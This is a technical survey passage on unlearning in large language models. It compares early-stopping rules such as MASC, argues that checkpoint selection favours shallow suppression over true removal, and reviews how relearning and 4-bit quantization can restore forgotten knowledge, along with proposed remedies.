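A single threshold for the whole forget set can be too strict for some items and too lenient for others. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) therefore sets a limit for each item. A language model writes a plausible substitute answer to each forget question, and training compares the loss on the real answer with the loss on the substitute. A penalty discourages further unlearning once the real answer has become too unlikely by comparison. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) limits the size of the edit instead. It updates a few layers, tests the model against a criterion such as verbatim memorization, and adds another layer to the update only if the model fails the test.

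### MASC, a method with a built-in stop

Rewinding requires a full run, storage for every checkpoint and a round of evaluations. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) presents MASC, a method designed to avoid these requirements. MASC ends training as soon as the forgotten text meets a condition the program can check as it runs.

For each token of a forgotten answer, MASC gives the model the true preceding text and computes a *restricted margin*. In the simplest version, this is

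margin = logit of the correct token − log(sum of e^logit over its k strongest rivals),

which equals the logarithm of the correct token's probability divided by the rivals' combined probability. The answer margin described earlier uses only the single strongest rival. Suppose that the correct token has a probability of 0.6 and its ten strongest rivals have 0.3 between them. The margin is log 2, or 0.69, and the correct token has two-thirds of the probability within this group. On TOFU, Di Gennaro and colleagues allow a share of up to 0.7, which is a margin of 0.85, so this token passes.

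The forget loss lowers the logits of answer tokens that are above the limit and raises those of competing tokens. It stops producing a gradient for a token once that token is slightly below the limit. A KL retain term helps preserve the model's other behavior. The *violation rate* is the share of answer tokens still above the limit, averaged over examples. At intervals, the program computes this rate on 8 to 16 forget examples from outside the current batch. Training stops the first time the rate is at or below a chosen tolerance.

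This condition limits how likely the model is to reproduce the text exactly. A token's probability among all tokens can't exceed its share within the smaller group, so every token that passes has a probability no higher than the limit. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If 80 of an answer's 100 tokens each have a probability of at most 0.5, the exact text has a probability of at most 0.5^80, or about 8 × 10^−25, even if the other 20 tokens are certain.

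The bound is looser with the settings used in the experiments. On TOFU, the tolerance was 0.475, so nearly half of the tokens could remain above the limit of 0.7. For a 20-token answer, the chance of sampling the whole answer is then at most 0.7^11, or about 2%. The rule also applies to an average over a small sample, so an individual answer can exceed the tolerance. The bound covers only text sampled from the model's probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.45 meets a limit of 0.5 but can still be the model's first choice, so a system that always picks the likeliest token might reproduce the passage.

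More importantly, the bound covers only verbatim reproduction. Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy it and still state the same fact in other words. The bound also doesn't rule out that brief fine-tuning would bring the answer back. They found that MASC withstood 4-bit rounding of the weights fairly well, but they did not test relearning.

Stopping once the target is met saves a lot of time. On the 10% TOFU task, MASC stopped after about 80 steps and took 88 seconds on one GPU, compared with 542 seconds for SimNPO and 983 for NPO with a KL term. The MASC model's replies overlapped with the forgotten answers about as much as the retrained model's did (ROUGE scores of 0.37 and 0.40), and its model utility was 0.67, slightly above the target model's 0.63. MASC trained only a small set of added weights, but training all the weights still took only 141 seconds. The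 baseline times also exclude the time needed to choose among checkpoints. The results on MUSE are more mixed.

| Model | News: verbatim | News: knowledge | News: utility | News: seconds | Books: verbatim | Books: knowledge | Books: utility | Books: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 57.3 | 66.5 | 54.9 | – | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 | – |
| Retrained model | 20.3 | 32.6 | 55.3 | – | 14.5 | 30.3 | 68.7 | – |
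| NPO with KL | 6.3 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 4,063 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 67.7 | 2,570 |
| SimNPO | 8.0 | 45.8 | 37.0 | 1,878 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 | 2,648 |
| MASC | 1.1 | 19.4 | 23.1 | 139 | 0.9 | 30.9 | 65.3 | 65 |

On Books, MASC nearly matched the retrained model on knowledge and lost little utility. On News, it overshot the retrained model on both forget scores and lost more than half of its utility. Its privacy leakage was 42 on News and −49 on Books, and its forget quality on TOFU was 3 × 10^−7, far below the 0.05 needed to pass. MASC was designed to stop at the right moment, but it still didn't match the retrained model on the most direct tests of a match. Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that current approximate methods offer no dependable privacy guarantee.

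The rule also depends on settings that someone has to choose. The tolerance was 0.10 on Books and 0.55 on News, which gives little guidance for a new dataset. Raising the number of rivals from 10 to 1,000 made the condition easier to meet, so training stopped a few steps sooner and the model recited much more of the answers it was meant to forget. The rule does not transfer easily to other methods either, because the violation rate hardly changed under GradDiff or SimNPO.

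### The cost of each further step

A different argument for short runs looks at what each update does to the rest of the model. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* estimates this with the *G-effect*, the dot product of two gradients:

G-effect = (gradient of the prediction loss on some data) · (gradient of the unlearning objective).

A small training step moves the weights against the second gradient, so it changes the prediction loss by roughly minus the step size times the G-effect. A negative G-effect means the loss will rise, which is the aim on the forget set but damage on the retain set.

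The researchers computed both values during a GA run of about 60 steps on the 5% TOFU task. Before about step 20, the effect on the forget set could exceed the damage to retained data. Between steps 20 and 40, both effects grew very large, and the damage matched or exceeded the gain. Both then shrank toward zero, but the damage had already occurred. Stopping near step 20 would have given the best trade-off between forgetting and damage to retained data.

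These values exaggerate the damage at the peak, because the experiments capped the gradient and used an optimizer that rescales each update. The timing of the peak is more reliable, since the loss on the forget set changed sharply over the same steps.

The paper's remedy multiplies each token's GA loss by a power of its current probability, which the researchers describe as working like early stopping. With the power of 5 used on this task, a token at 50% probability gets 3% of the full weight. With a KL term in both cases, the weighting raised model utility from 0 under GA to 0.64. Extraction strength on the forget set fell from 0.77 to 0.005. Forget quality stayed close to zero, so the model did not resemble the retrained one, but the researchers aimed to erase as much of the targeted knowledge as possible rather than to match that model. Even so, they too conclude that the extent of unlearning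 needs careful control.

Stopping sooner helps only if the early steps are good. Yin and colleagues took models that had already been through unlearning and trained them further to lower the answer margins, stopping after 20 or 40 steps or once the margin reached a set depth. For models that came from GradDiff, utility was zero in all five settings. The researchers attribute the damage to pressure applied in the wrong place rather than to training for too long, and argue that a good stopping rule should consider membership inference and general capability.

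Dolgova and Stich's results support short runs more directly. They train a small teacher model on retained pictures that resemble the deleted ones, then use its predictions as new labels for the deleted pictures. The unlearned classifier came close to the retrained one within the first few of 20 epochs, and further training changed little. The full procedure took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

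That finding may depend on the labels, which already estimate what the retrained model would predict. Extra epochs then waste time but do not move the model away from the retrained one. Dolgova and Stich show that repeated training on random labels instead moves a logistic regression model toward even odds on every example, which retraining does not do. GA and NPO resemble random labels because neither loss has its minimum at the retrained model, so the stopping time matters much more for them.

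### Matching outputs and matching weights

The main criticism of early stopping is that a model can match the retrained model's answers through suppression alone, which none of these stopping rules would detect. In *PrivUn* (2026), attackers recovered less than 1% of the private data from unlearned models in one scenario, but recovery was high in another. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* lists other studies that recovered forgotten facts with adversarial prompts, translated questions, or brief retraining on unrelated text.

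Defenders can reply that some uses of unlearning only require changing the model's outputs. If a publisher objects to a chatbot reciting its articles, and users can reach the model only through the company's interface, then stopping the recitation resolves the complaint. Removing the remaining traces from the weights would reduce the model's utility and give the publisher nothing it asked for. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that a model that answers "I don't know" too often may be tolerable to someone who only wants to block certain content, but not to someone who wants to imitate retraining.

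This reply is much weaker for models with public weights, since anyone can fine-tune them. Even if users can only reach the model through an interface, an answer given in translation still counts as an output, so the company has to test the prompts that a determined user would try.

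## The case that selection favors the shallowest edit that passes

The usual ways of choosing a checkpoint may favor suppression over removal. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many different edits to the weights lower the forget metrics by the same amount.
2. Edits that leave the stored knowledge in place tend to cost less utility than edits that take it out.
3. Experimenters choose checkpoints and settings by forget metrics and utility alone.
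4. Therefore, they tend to keep edits that suppress knowledge instead of removing it.

The argument combines claims that several papers make separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) come closest to stating all of it in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They suggest that the small learning rates and retain terms experimenters use to protect utility also keep weight changes to a minimum. TOFU and MUSE use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of Llama-3-8B. The paper uses this hypothesis to explain why rounding the weights can restore unlearned knowledge. But the hypothesis concerns how far the weights move, and a small change is not necessarily shallow.

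*SoK* states a version of the second premise, saying that true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which may harm utility. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls superficial forgetting a "shortcut". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shortcut in safety training, which mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's replies. These last two papers describe what training does to a model, while the selection argument is about which of the resulting models people keep.

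### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that the answer margin for one fact equals its stored strength minus a block that acts only on that topic. The strength starts at 6 and the block at 0, so the margin is 6. Removing a unit of strength costs 3 points of utility, perhaps because other topics use the same weights, while adding a unit of block costs only 0.5. The model passes the forgetting test when the margin is 0 or less, and it may lose at most 5 points of utility. If training removes s units of strength and adds b units of block, then

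margin = 6 − s − b

utility cost = 3s + 0.5b.

Blocking alone lowers utility by 3 points and passes, while removal alone lowers it by 18 points, far over the limit. A mix that brings the margin exactly to 0 lowers utility by 3 + 2.5s points, where s is the units of removal, so the limit allows at most 0.8 units. An experimenter who picks the passing edit with the highest utility removes nothing, and anyone who later undoes the block restores the full margin of 6.

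Choosing the edit with the lowest margin within the utility limit leads to the same result. Ten units of block lower utility by exactly 5 points and bring the margin to −4, while removal that lowers utility by the same amount brings the margin only to 4.3.

These results depend on the invented point losses. If each unit of removal lost 0.4 points, removal alone would lose 2.4, and the experimenter would choose it over blocking. This could happen if the model stored the fact in a few weights that other topics hardly use.

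### How three safeguards affect the edit

Early stopping, choosing among runs and adding a retain term all protect utility, but they affect the edit differently. Suppose gradient descent minimizes the margin plus w times the utility cost, where w is the weight of the retain term. Each step then removes strength in proportion to 1 − 3w and adds block in proportion to 1 − 0.5w. Once w reaches one-third, training removes no strength. The table shows each run when its margin reaches 0.

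| Retain weight w | Strength removed | Block added | Utility cost | Within the 5-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 10.5 | No |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 7.6 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | Yes |

The retain term changes the direction of training, so every step does more blocking and less removal. Choosing among runs does not change the runs themselves, but the utility limit excludes the two that remove the most, and preferring high utility leads to choosing the one that removes nothing.

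Early stopping makes the edit smaller without changing the mix of removal and blocking. With no retain term, the run reaches the 5-point limit after removing 1.4 units of strength and adding 1.4 units of block. The margin is still 3.1, so this checkpoint fails the forgetting test. Early stopping here leaves forgetting visibly incomplete rather than hiding the knowledge. In a real model, the mix might change during the run, and the stopping point would then also affect depth.

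### Different edits with the same forgetting score

There is strong evidence for the first premise. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, give an example. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because it has lost the fact, lost the meaning of "capital", or stopped expecting an answer after "is". Comparing weight updates in a small Llama model, they estimated that unlearning this sentence also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly.

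*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) shows that a model can closely match the ideal outputs and still retain unwanted knowledge. The researchers trained two models, one that started with the knowledge and one that started from random weights, to copy the outputs of a third that had never seen the unwanted data. Both copied them closely. When the researchers then fine-tuned the two models on the forget set for 500 steps, the one that had started with the knowledge relearned it quickly, while the other was more resistant.

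Yang and colleagues found large differences among standard unlearning methods in a relearning test. They unlearned facts about celebrities from Llama-3.2-3B, stopping each run when accuracy on the forget set fell to 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three options. After stopping, they set aside the questions the model still answered correctly, so every method started the relearning test at 0%. They fine-tuned each model on 10% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent for the target model and five of the seven methods.

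| Model | Retained facts | General benchmarks | Forgotten facts after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 89.2 | 57.4 | – |
| GA | 58.4 | 54.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 77.8 | 56.3 | 52.6 |
| GradDiff | 81.0 | 55.8 | 48.1 |
| NPO | 77.6 | 59.5 | 18.3 |
| SSIUU | 84.7 | 56.3 | 14.8 |

The results for GA, RMU and GradDiff are well above the guessing rate, so those models probably still held much of the knowledge. The results for NPO and SSIUU stayed below that rate.

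SSIUU, a method from Yang and colleagues, builds on their analysis of which neurons support or oppose the forgotten answer. They estimate a neuron's influence by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. After ordinary unlearning, opposing influence had usually grown more than supporting influence had shrunk, much like the block in the illustration. SSIUU adds a penalty to GradDiff that discourages growth in opposing influence, so training has to weaken the neurons that support the answer.

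Forget scores also don't show whether damage is permanent. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put a 6-billion-parameter model through 100 successive unlearning requests by training it on random labels. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 0.1% at a low learning rate and to 0.0% at a rate six times higher. Brief fine-tuning on the forget set then raised that accuracy to 80.8% in the low-rate model but only 4.3% in the high-rate model. The high-rate model's accuracy on the retain set also stayed below 3%, so it had lost more than the forgotten material. Before the fine-tuning, both models scored below 1% on the retain set, so neither would have met a reasonable utility limit.

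However, recovery does not always mean that unlearning was poor. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that some methods reached 0% accuracy on the forget set even though the researchers could fully restore the information. But they could also restore much of it in retrained models, and they attribute this to features learned during pretraining. This is another reason to also run relearning tests on the retrained model.

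### The cost of removal

The second premise is harder to support. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) offers some evidence that deeper forgetting reduces utility more. Its method unlearns a target fact along with other facts that could help the model recover it. With NPO and a retain term on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, this raised the forgetting score from 0.387 to 0.999 but cut one measure of utility from 0.926 to 0.196. Choosing a smaller set of supporting facts that still cuts the paths to the target raised utility to 0.844 but lowered the forgetting score to 0.583.

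This experiment varied how many facts the model had to forget, so some of the drop in utility may come from losing useful facts. It doesn't show that removing a single fact reduces utility more than suppressing it does.

Yang and colleagues' results on celebrity facts are evidence against this claim. GA did the most damage to retained facts and was the easiest to reverse, while SSIUU did the least damage and was the hardest to reverse. Choosing the model that best preserved retained facts would therefore have selected the one that best resisted relearning.

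Their results on TOFU fit the argument much better. The table compares SSIUU with RMU, using ROUGE scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Forget set | Retained authors | Real authors and world facts | Forget set after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 90.4 | 93.5 | 91.5 | – |
| RMU | 14.0 | 93.7 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| SSIUU | 17.8 | 92.7 | 91.7 | 31.8 |

Before relearning, RMU scores at least as well as SSIUU on every measure, so the usual selection rules would favor it, although the differences in utility are small. Yet fine-tuning the RMU model on 10% of the forget set brings back almost all of the rest. Fine-tuning can also teach the model the style of the answers, but that alone would not explain the large gap between the two methods after relearning.

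Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, explain how an edit could be durable and still do little damage to a model's other abilities. When a model reads text about hazardous biology, its activations vary most along directions that represent common words and broad topics such as viruses. Standard unlearning methods concentrate their changes in these directions, which damages other abilities because harmless text uses the same directions. The changes are also easy to reverse, because an attacker who fine-tunes the model on similar text concentrates changes there too.

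RepSelect weakens these shared directions before each update, so more of the change is in directions specific to the forget set. Sondej and colleagues compared it with five standard methods, allowing each the same small change in the model's predictions on ordinary text. After relearning hazardous biology, Llama-3.1-8B assigned the correct answers an average probability per token of 3.8% with RepSelect and 14.8% with NPO. The original model scored 16.8% after the same fine-tuning. RepSelect's MMLU accuracy was 63.8%, compared with 64.0% for the original.

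In the illustration, RepSelect would lose less utility for each unit of removal, so the second premise may hold for some methods and not others. In Sondej and Yang's earlier experiments, forgetting achieved before the loss on retained data had risen by 0.1% survived fine-tuning, which also suggests that a small edit can be durable.

### Selecting models by what an attacker can recover

The third premise describes common practice, but experimenters can select differently. Sondej and colleagues ran 30 trials for each method, model and dataset, and scored each trial by how much of the forgotten material came back after fine-tuning. These fine-tuning runs took 325 GPU-hours, compared with 620 for unlearning, so selecting this way increased the compute used by about half.

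Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect reduced the post-relearning probability by 4 to 40 times as much as the best standard method did. This is a problem for the argument, because if choosing by the wrong scores were the main cause of shallow edits, choosing by recovery should have produced durable forgetting with the standard methods too.

Selection therefore can't be the whole explanation. The standard methods may be unable to produce a durable edit, or the utility limit may have excluded the durable edits they could produce. The searches all used the same limit, but Sondej and colleagues raised the limit by up to 30 times in a separate test of unlearning hazardous biology in Llama-3.1-8B. The probability after relearning stayed above 11% for every standard method. This suggests that the methods can't produce a durable edit, although the settings had been tuned for the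 original limit.

### Three predictions

If the argument is right, a looser utility limit should leave less knowledge to recover, but only under a further assumption. In the illustration, raising the limit from 5 points to 10 would allow up to 2.8 units of removal, but an experimenter who prefers the highest utility would still remove none. The limit matters more if blocking is limited too. If the block can't exceed 4 units, passing the forgetting test would require at least 2 units of removal, and the whole edit would lower utility by at least 8 points. A 5-point limit would then exclude every passing edit, while an 8-point limit would allow one that removes a third of the stored strength.

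By this argument, later checkpoints should be harder to reverse as long as training is still removing knowledge. In the run with a retain weight of 0.2, training for twice as long would remove 3.7 units of strength instead of 1.8. With a weight of 0.4, it would only add more block. The forget score could fall in either case, so experimenters need a relearning test to tell them apart.

Finally, continued unlearning should remove more knowledge if the rest of the model is protected from damage. The kind of protection matters, because a strong retain term can itself favor blocking. Changing only weights that other topics rarely use could instead reduce the utility lost to removal. If each unit of removal lowered utility by 0.6 points instead of 3, removing all of the strength would lower it by 3.6 points, within the 5-point limit. Blocking would still lower it by only 3 points, so an experimenter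 who wanted removal would have to keep training beyond the first checkpoint that passes, or test for recovery before choosing.

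## Small weight changes and the return of knowledge after 4-bit rounding

Companies often compress a language model before release by rounding its weights to a small set of allowed values, a step known as *quantization*. A 4-bit format allows 16 values and needs about a quarter of the memory of the usual 16-bit formats. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the developers of NPO, found that quantization can bring back text that a model appeared to have forgotten. Simple rounding uses no information about the forget set, so any forgotten text it brings back must still have been recoverable from the weights.

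The researchers attribute this to the low learning rates and retain terms that protect utility. These keep the unlearned weights so close to the target model's that rounding can make the two models nearly identical. If this explanation is right, the checkpoints that pass utility tests contain small, fragile edits, which is part of the selection argument.

### Learning rates and the size of the edit

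MUSE and TOFU use learning rates at or below 10^−5 for unlearning, and Zhang and colleagues found the same in RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting famous people. Ordinary training of large models uses rates at least ten times as high, from 10^−4 for the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 to 3 × 10^−4 for Llama-3-8B.

The learning rate largely determines how far each weight can move. AdamW, the optimizer in these MUSE experiments, rescales gradients so that one update usually moves a weight by about the learning rate or less. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured the changes after running GradDiff on MUSE's News task at a learning rate of 10^−5. The weights had moved by 3 × 10^−5 on average, or about three full-size updates in the same direction, and 83% of them had not changed.

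Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, derive a similar limit from the utility constraint itself. Suppose that unlearning may raise the retain loss by at most e and spreads its changes evenly over n weights. Let F be the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities on retained data, which measures how sensitive that data is to the weights. Each weight can then move by at most about

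√(2e / (nF)).

With e = 0.02, F = 1 and all 8 billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the limit is 2.2 × 10^−6. The narrowest step in NF4, a common 4-bit format, is 8.4 × 10^−4, about 380 times larger. Restricting the edit to 1% of the weights raises the limit only tenfold, because the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights edited.

### How rounding can undo an edit

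In the simplest scheme, the allowed values are evenly spaced, and the distance between them depends on the largest weight in a group:

step = largest absolute weight / 2^(bits − 1).

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the largest weight is 200. The 4-bit step is 200/8 = 25, so every weight from −12.5 up to 12.5 rounds to 0. The 8-bit step is 200/128, or about 1.56. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 8, 4-bit rounding turns both values into 0 and erases the change. With 8 bits they become about 3.1 and 7.8, which preserves most of the change.

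The paper's claim that a weight must change by more than 12.5 to alter its 4-bit rounded value is true only for a weight that starts at 0. Moving a weight from 12 to 13 crosses a rounding boundary and changes its rounded value from 0 to 25, while moving one from −12 to 12 leaves its rounded value at 0. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 1 has a 4% chance of crossing one, and each crossing moves the rounded weight by 25, so the average movement is still 1.

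Rounding replaces many small changes with a few large jumps, which makes the edit noisier without shrinking it on average. For a change of 1, the standard deviation of the rounded movement is 4.9 with 4 bits and 0.75 with 8 bits. Whether unlearning survives depends on the size of the changes and on how well its effect on the model's outputs tolerates this noise.

### Results on MUSE

Zhang and colleagues tested GA and NPO, each in three versions: without a retain term, with a cross-entropy retain term and with a KL retain term. They trained for ten epochs on News and five on Books at a constant learning rate of 10^−5, then rounded the finished models without further training. The table shows the results for GA with a KL term on Books.

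| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Target model, 4-bit | 85.3 | 36.8 | −60.1 | 50.5 |
| Retrained model, 4-bit | 13.6 | 24.1 | −3.2 | 62.0 |
| GA with KL | 13.0 | 15.1 | −40.8 | 33.7 |
| GA with KL, 8-bit | 12.4 | 10.1 | −37.9 | 35.1 |
| GA with KL, 4-bit | 75.6 | 34.6 | −60.0 | 51.3 |

The model still seems to have forgotten the books at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it recites them almost as well as the 4-bit target model does. The 4-bit retrained model still can't recite them. Another table in the paper gives the same 4-bit scores for this method but different full-precision scores, with a verbatim score of 23.8 and a utility of 51.9, so the exact size of the jump is uncertain, though it is large either way.

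Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned with retain terms kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The 83% appears to be measured against the 4-bit target model, which itself remembers less than the full-precision one. On that basis, a simple average of the verbatim and knowledge scores in their main table gives similar results, 23% and 86%. Measured against the full-precision target model, the 4-bit figure is 62%. Some of this measured knowledge would also remain after retraining, since the 4-bit retrained model scores 36.0 on knowledge for News, compared with 54.4 for the 4-bit target model. The verbatim scores on Books are the clearest evidence of recovery.

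GA without a retain term was an exception. Its forget scores stayed at zero after rounding, but so did its utility, because training had already ruined the model. NPO without a retain term had also reached zero on News, yet 4-bit rounding raised its knowledge score to 25.4 and its utility to 27.9. Both runs used the same learning rate, so the choice of loss also matters. GA's gradient does not fade as NPO's does, so GA probably moved the weights further.

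GPTQ and AWQ, which are more elaborate rounding methods, gave almost the same results on News. They adjust the rounding to preserve the model's behavior on sample text, but that text is usually general, so preserving behavior on it doesn't require preserving the forgetting. The effect varied more on RWKU, where accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about the forgotten people rose from 46.1% to 64.6% for GA but only from 46.2% to 48.9% for NPO.

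### Is the small size of the edit enough to explain this?

Rounding appears to have largely reversed the edit on MUSE. On News, the 4-bit version of NPO with a KL term came within one point of the 4-bit target model on all four measures. Similarly, in Mishra and Mehreen's own GradDiff run, rounding raised the verbatim score from 0.0 to 24.4 and utility from 0.7 to 49.0, slightly above the 4-bit target model's 47.7. Random damage to the weights would be unlikely to restore utility like this.

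Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) propose another explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They argue that unlearning finds a narrow region of weights where the model forgets, and that rounding pushes the model out of it. For one model trained on News, they plotted the losses along two random directions and found that the forget loss rose much more steeply than the retain loss. This could explain why forgetting is more fragile than other behavior, but not why the scores return so precisely to those of the 4-bit target model. Their baseline scores match those of Zhang and colleagues exactly, so they aren't an independent replication.

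The small size of the weight changes cannot fully explain the return of knowledge either. The MUSE researchers had taught the target models the forget sets by fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10^−5, the same rate that Zhang and colleagues used for unlearning. If rounding erased every change made at that rate, it would have erased this knowledge too. Yet after 4-bit rounding, the target model's lead over the retrained model in verbatim score fell only from 85.5 points to 71.7 on Books, and from 37.6 to 15.7 on News. The original fine-tuning may have moved the weights further because it also covered the retain set, but part of the knowledge survived, so a low learning rate does not by itself mean that rounding will erase a change.

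Counts of unchanged weights have a similar limitation. Mishra and Mehreen found that over 99.9% of weights had the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning, which they take as evidence that rounding removes the edit. But about 99% of weights were also unchanged at 8 bits, and 8-bit models generally stay unlearned, so the remaining 1% may be enough to preserve the edit. Their 4-bit count also used a single step of 0.268 for the whole model. That is over 300 times the narrowest NF4 step that Sadhu and colleagues calculated for a newer Llama model, so a finer format would probably preserve more of the changes.

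Much less knowledge returns on other tests. Sadhu and colleagues used NPO to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3.1-8B, which lowered accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions from 76% to 44%. After 4-bit rounding, accuracy was 42%. The model kept most of its general ability, with MMLU accuracy at full precision falling from 60% to 56%. Under every standard method they tested, the weight changes were 47 to 828 times smaller than the NF4 step. Accuracy on the hazardous questions nevertheless stayed low after rounding, perhaps because choosing among four answers requires less precise knowledge than reciting a passage.

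Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, did not reproduce the recovery, even on MUSE. Ordinary fine-tuning with either GradDiff or GA plus a KL term brought the verbatim score on Books to zero, and it stayed there after 4-bit rounding. GradDiff's full-precision utility was 68.7, close to the target model's 69.6. On News, the same two methods caused so little forgetting that there was almost nothing for rounding to restore. Different training settings may explain the conflict with the earlier results, but these results show that recovery is not inevitable.

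Early stopping doesn't guarantee that knowledge will return after 4-bit rounding. The MASC method stops training as soon as the forgotten text meets its target. When Di Gennaro and colleagues rounded their MASC-trained Books model to 4 bits, its verbatim score stayed at 0.9 and its knowledge score fell from 30.9 to 25.5. On News, the knowledge score rose from 19.4 to 28.8 but remained below the retrained model's.

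### SURE

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, makes larger changes to fewer parts of the model. It measures the gradient of the forget loss for each module, such as an attention head or a feed-forward layer, and trains only the modules with the largest gradients. In the final settings, it trained the top 1% to 10% of modules at a learning rate of 10^−4, ten times the usual rate. The table shows 4-bit results on Books with and without SURE.

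| Method | Verbatim: without | Verbatim: with | Knowledge: without | Knowledge: with | Utility: without | Utility: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 17.9 | 0.0 | 33.7 | 4.8 | 51.9 | 46.2 |
| GA with KL | 75.6 | 16.4 | 34.6 | 28.4 | 51.3 | 35.5 |
| NPO with cross-entropy | 66.0 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 24.4 | 53.2 | 43.2 |
| NPO with KL | 70.9 | 16.1 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 50.4 | 34.9 |

SURE greatly reduced recitation but reduced knowledge much less in three of the four cases, and it lowered utility by 6 to 16 points. With GradDiff, the model's full-precision score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 35.1 to 0.2, and its score on trivia questions fell to zero. Some of that model's apparent forgetting may therefore be general damage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SURE is very sensitive to its settings.

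They also tried the higher learning rate on all the weights. Utility on Books fell below 2 in three of the four cases. The exception was NPO with a cross-entropy term, which kept 54.2, more than it did with SURE. Experimenters who require reasonable utility would have rejected the other three models. This supports the claim that utility limits favor small weight changes, at least when training changes every weight.

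On News, the more fragile model can also have better full-precision scores. For NPO with a cross-entropy term, SURE raised the full-precision verbatim score from 0.3 to 23.4 and lowered utility from 38.6 to 33.7, so the model without SURE looks better on both measures. After 4-bit rounding, however, the verbatim score of the model without SURE rises to 33.2, while the SURE model's is 21.1.

### QUAIL and later remedies

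QUAIL, Mishra and Mehreen's method, tries to make unlearning survive 4-bit rounding by changing the model's outputs more. It adds a penalty whenever a logit on a forgotten example is within 0.5 of its original value. Many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in a logit, so larger logit changes do not require larger weight changes, contrary to Mishra and Mehreen's argument. Their results on News are correspondingly weak. With 4 bits, GradDiff had a verbatim score of 24.4 without the penalty and between 24.2 and 37.0 in versions with it, compared with 36.2 for the target model.

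Other methods concentrate the changes. *Forgetting Only What Matters* reports that edits confined to a few layers cross 4-bit boundaries more often than edits spread across the model. Abitante and colleagues freeze the original weights and train small added matrices, which they merge into the model before rounding. This allows learning rates of 10^−4 or more. On Books, GA with a KL term then had verbatim and knowledge scores near zero even after 4-bit rounding, and its utility was 50.3, compared with 44.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. On News, their method often left more of the articles in the model than ordinary fine-tuning did.

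MANSU, a method by Sadhu and colleagues, guarantees that weight changes are large enough to cross a rounding boundary. It edits only the layers that contribute most to the forgotten answers and avoids the weights most important to retained data. After training, it enlarges any change smaller than a 4-bit step to a full step. Accuracy on hazardous biology fell to 43% at full precision and 39% at 4 bits, while MMLU accuracy was 57%. However, rounding did not restore the knowledge in a version without the enlargement either, where accuracy went from 51% to 50%, so the guarantee may not have been necessary on this test.

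During training, Wang and colleagues simulate rounding on a small share of the weights that matter much more for forgetting than for retained data, and they update only selected layers. With GA and a KL term on News, their 4-bit model had a verbatim score of 22.2 and a utility of 38.9, compared with 19.3 and 32.5 for SURE. *KUDA* (2026), a method that changes the model's internal representations, also kept most of its forgetting after rounding, with some loss of utility.

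### Surviving rounding without removing knowledge

An unlearning edit can survive rounding and still only suppress the knowledge. Sadhu and colleagues tested LUNAR, which trains one layer to redirect the model's internal activations. LUNAR lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 76% to 62%, and rounding raised it only to 64%. Yet the mechanism behind the original answers was almost intact after unlearning. The researchers compared how much each connection in the mechanism contributed before and after, and the change scored only 0.04, where 0 means no change and 1 roughly means that the mechanism has collapsed.

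Relearning tests show the same problem on a larger scale. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) rounded unlearned TOFU models to 4 bits and separately fine-tuned them on the forget set for one epoch. They trained 150 models with eight methods and, for each metric, tested those that kept at least 80% of their utility and appeared to have forgotten. A stability score of 1 means that rounding did not change the metric, or that relearning changed it by the same amount as in the retrained model. ROUGE scored 0.93 for rounding and 0.20 for relearning, and the truth ratio scored 0.996 and 0.23. Dorna and colleagues had found a similar contrast for ROUGE, with scores of 0.93 and 0.48 on a slightly different scale.

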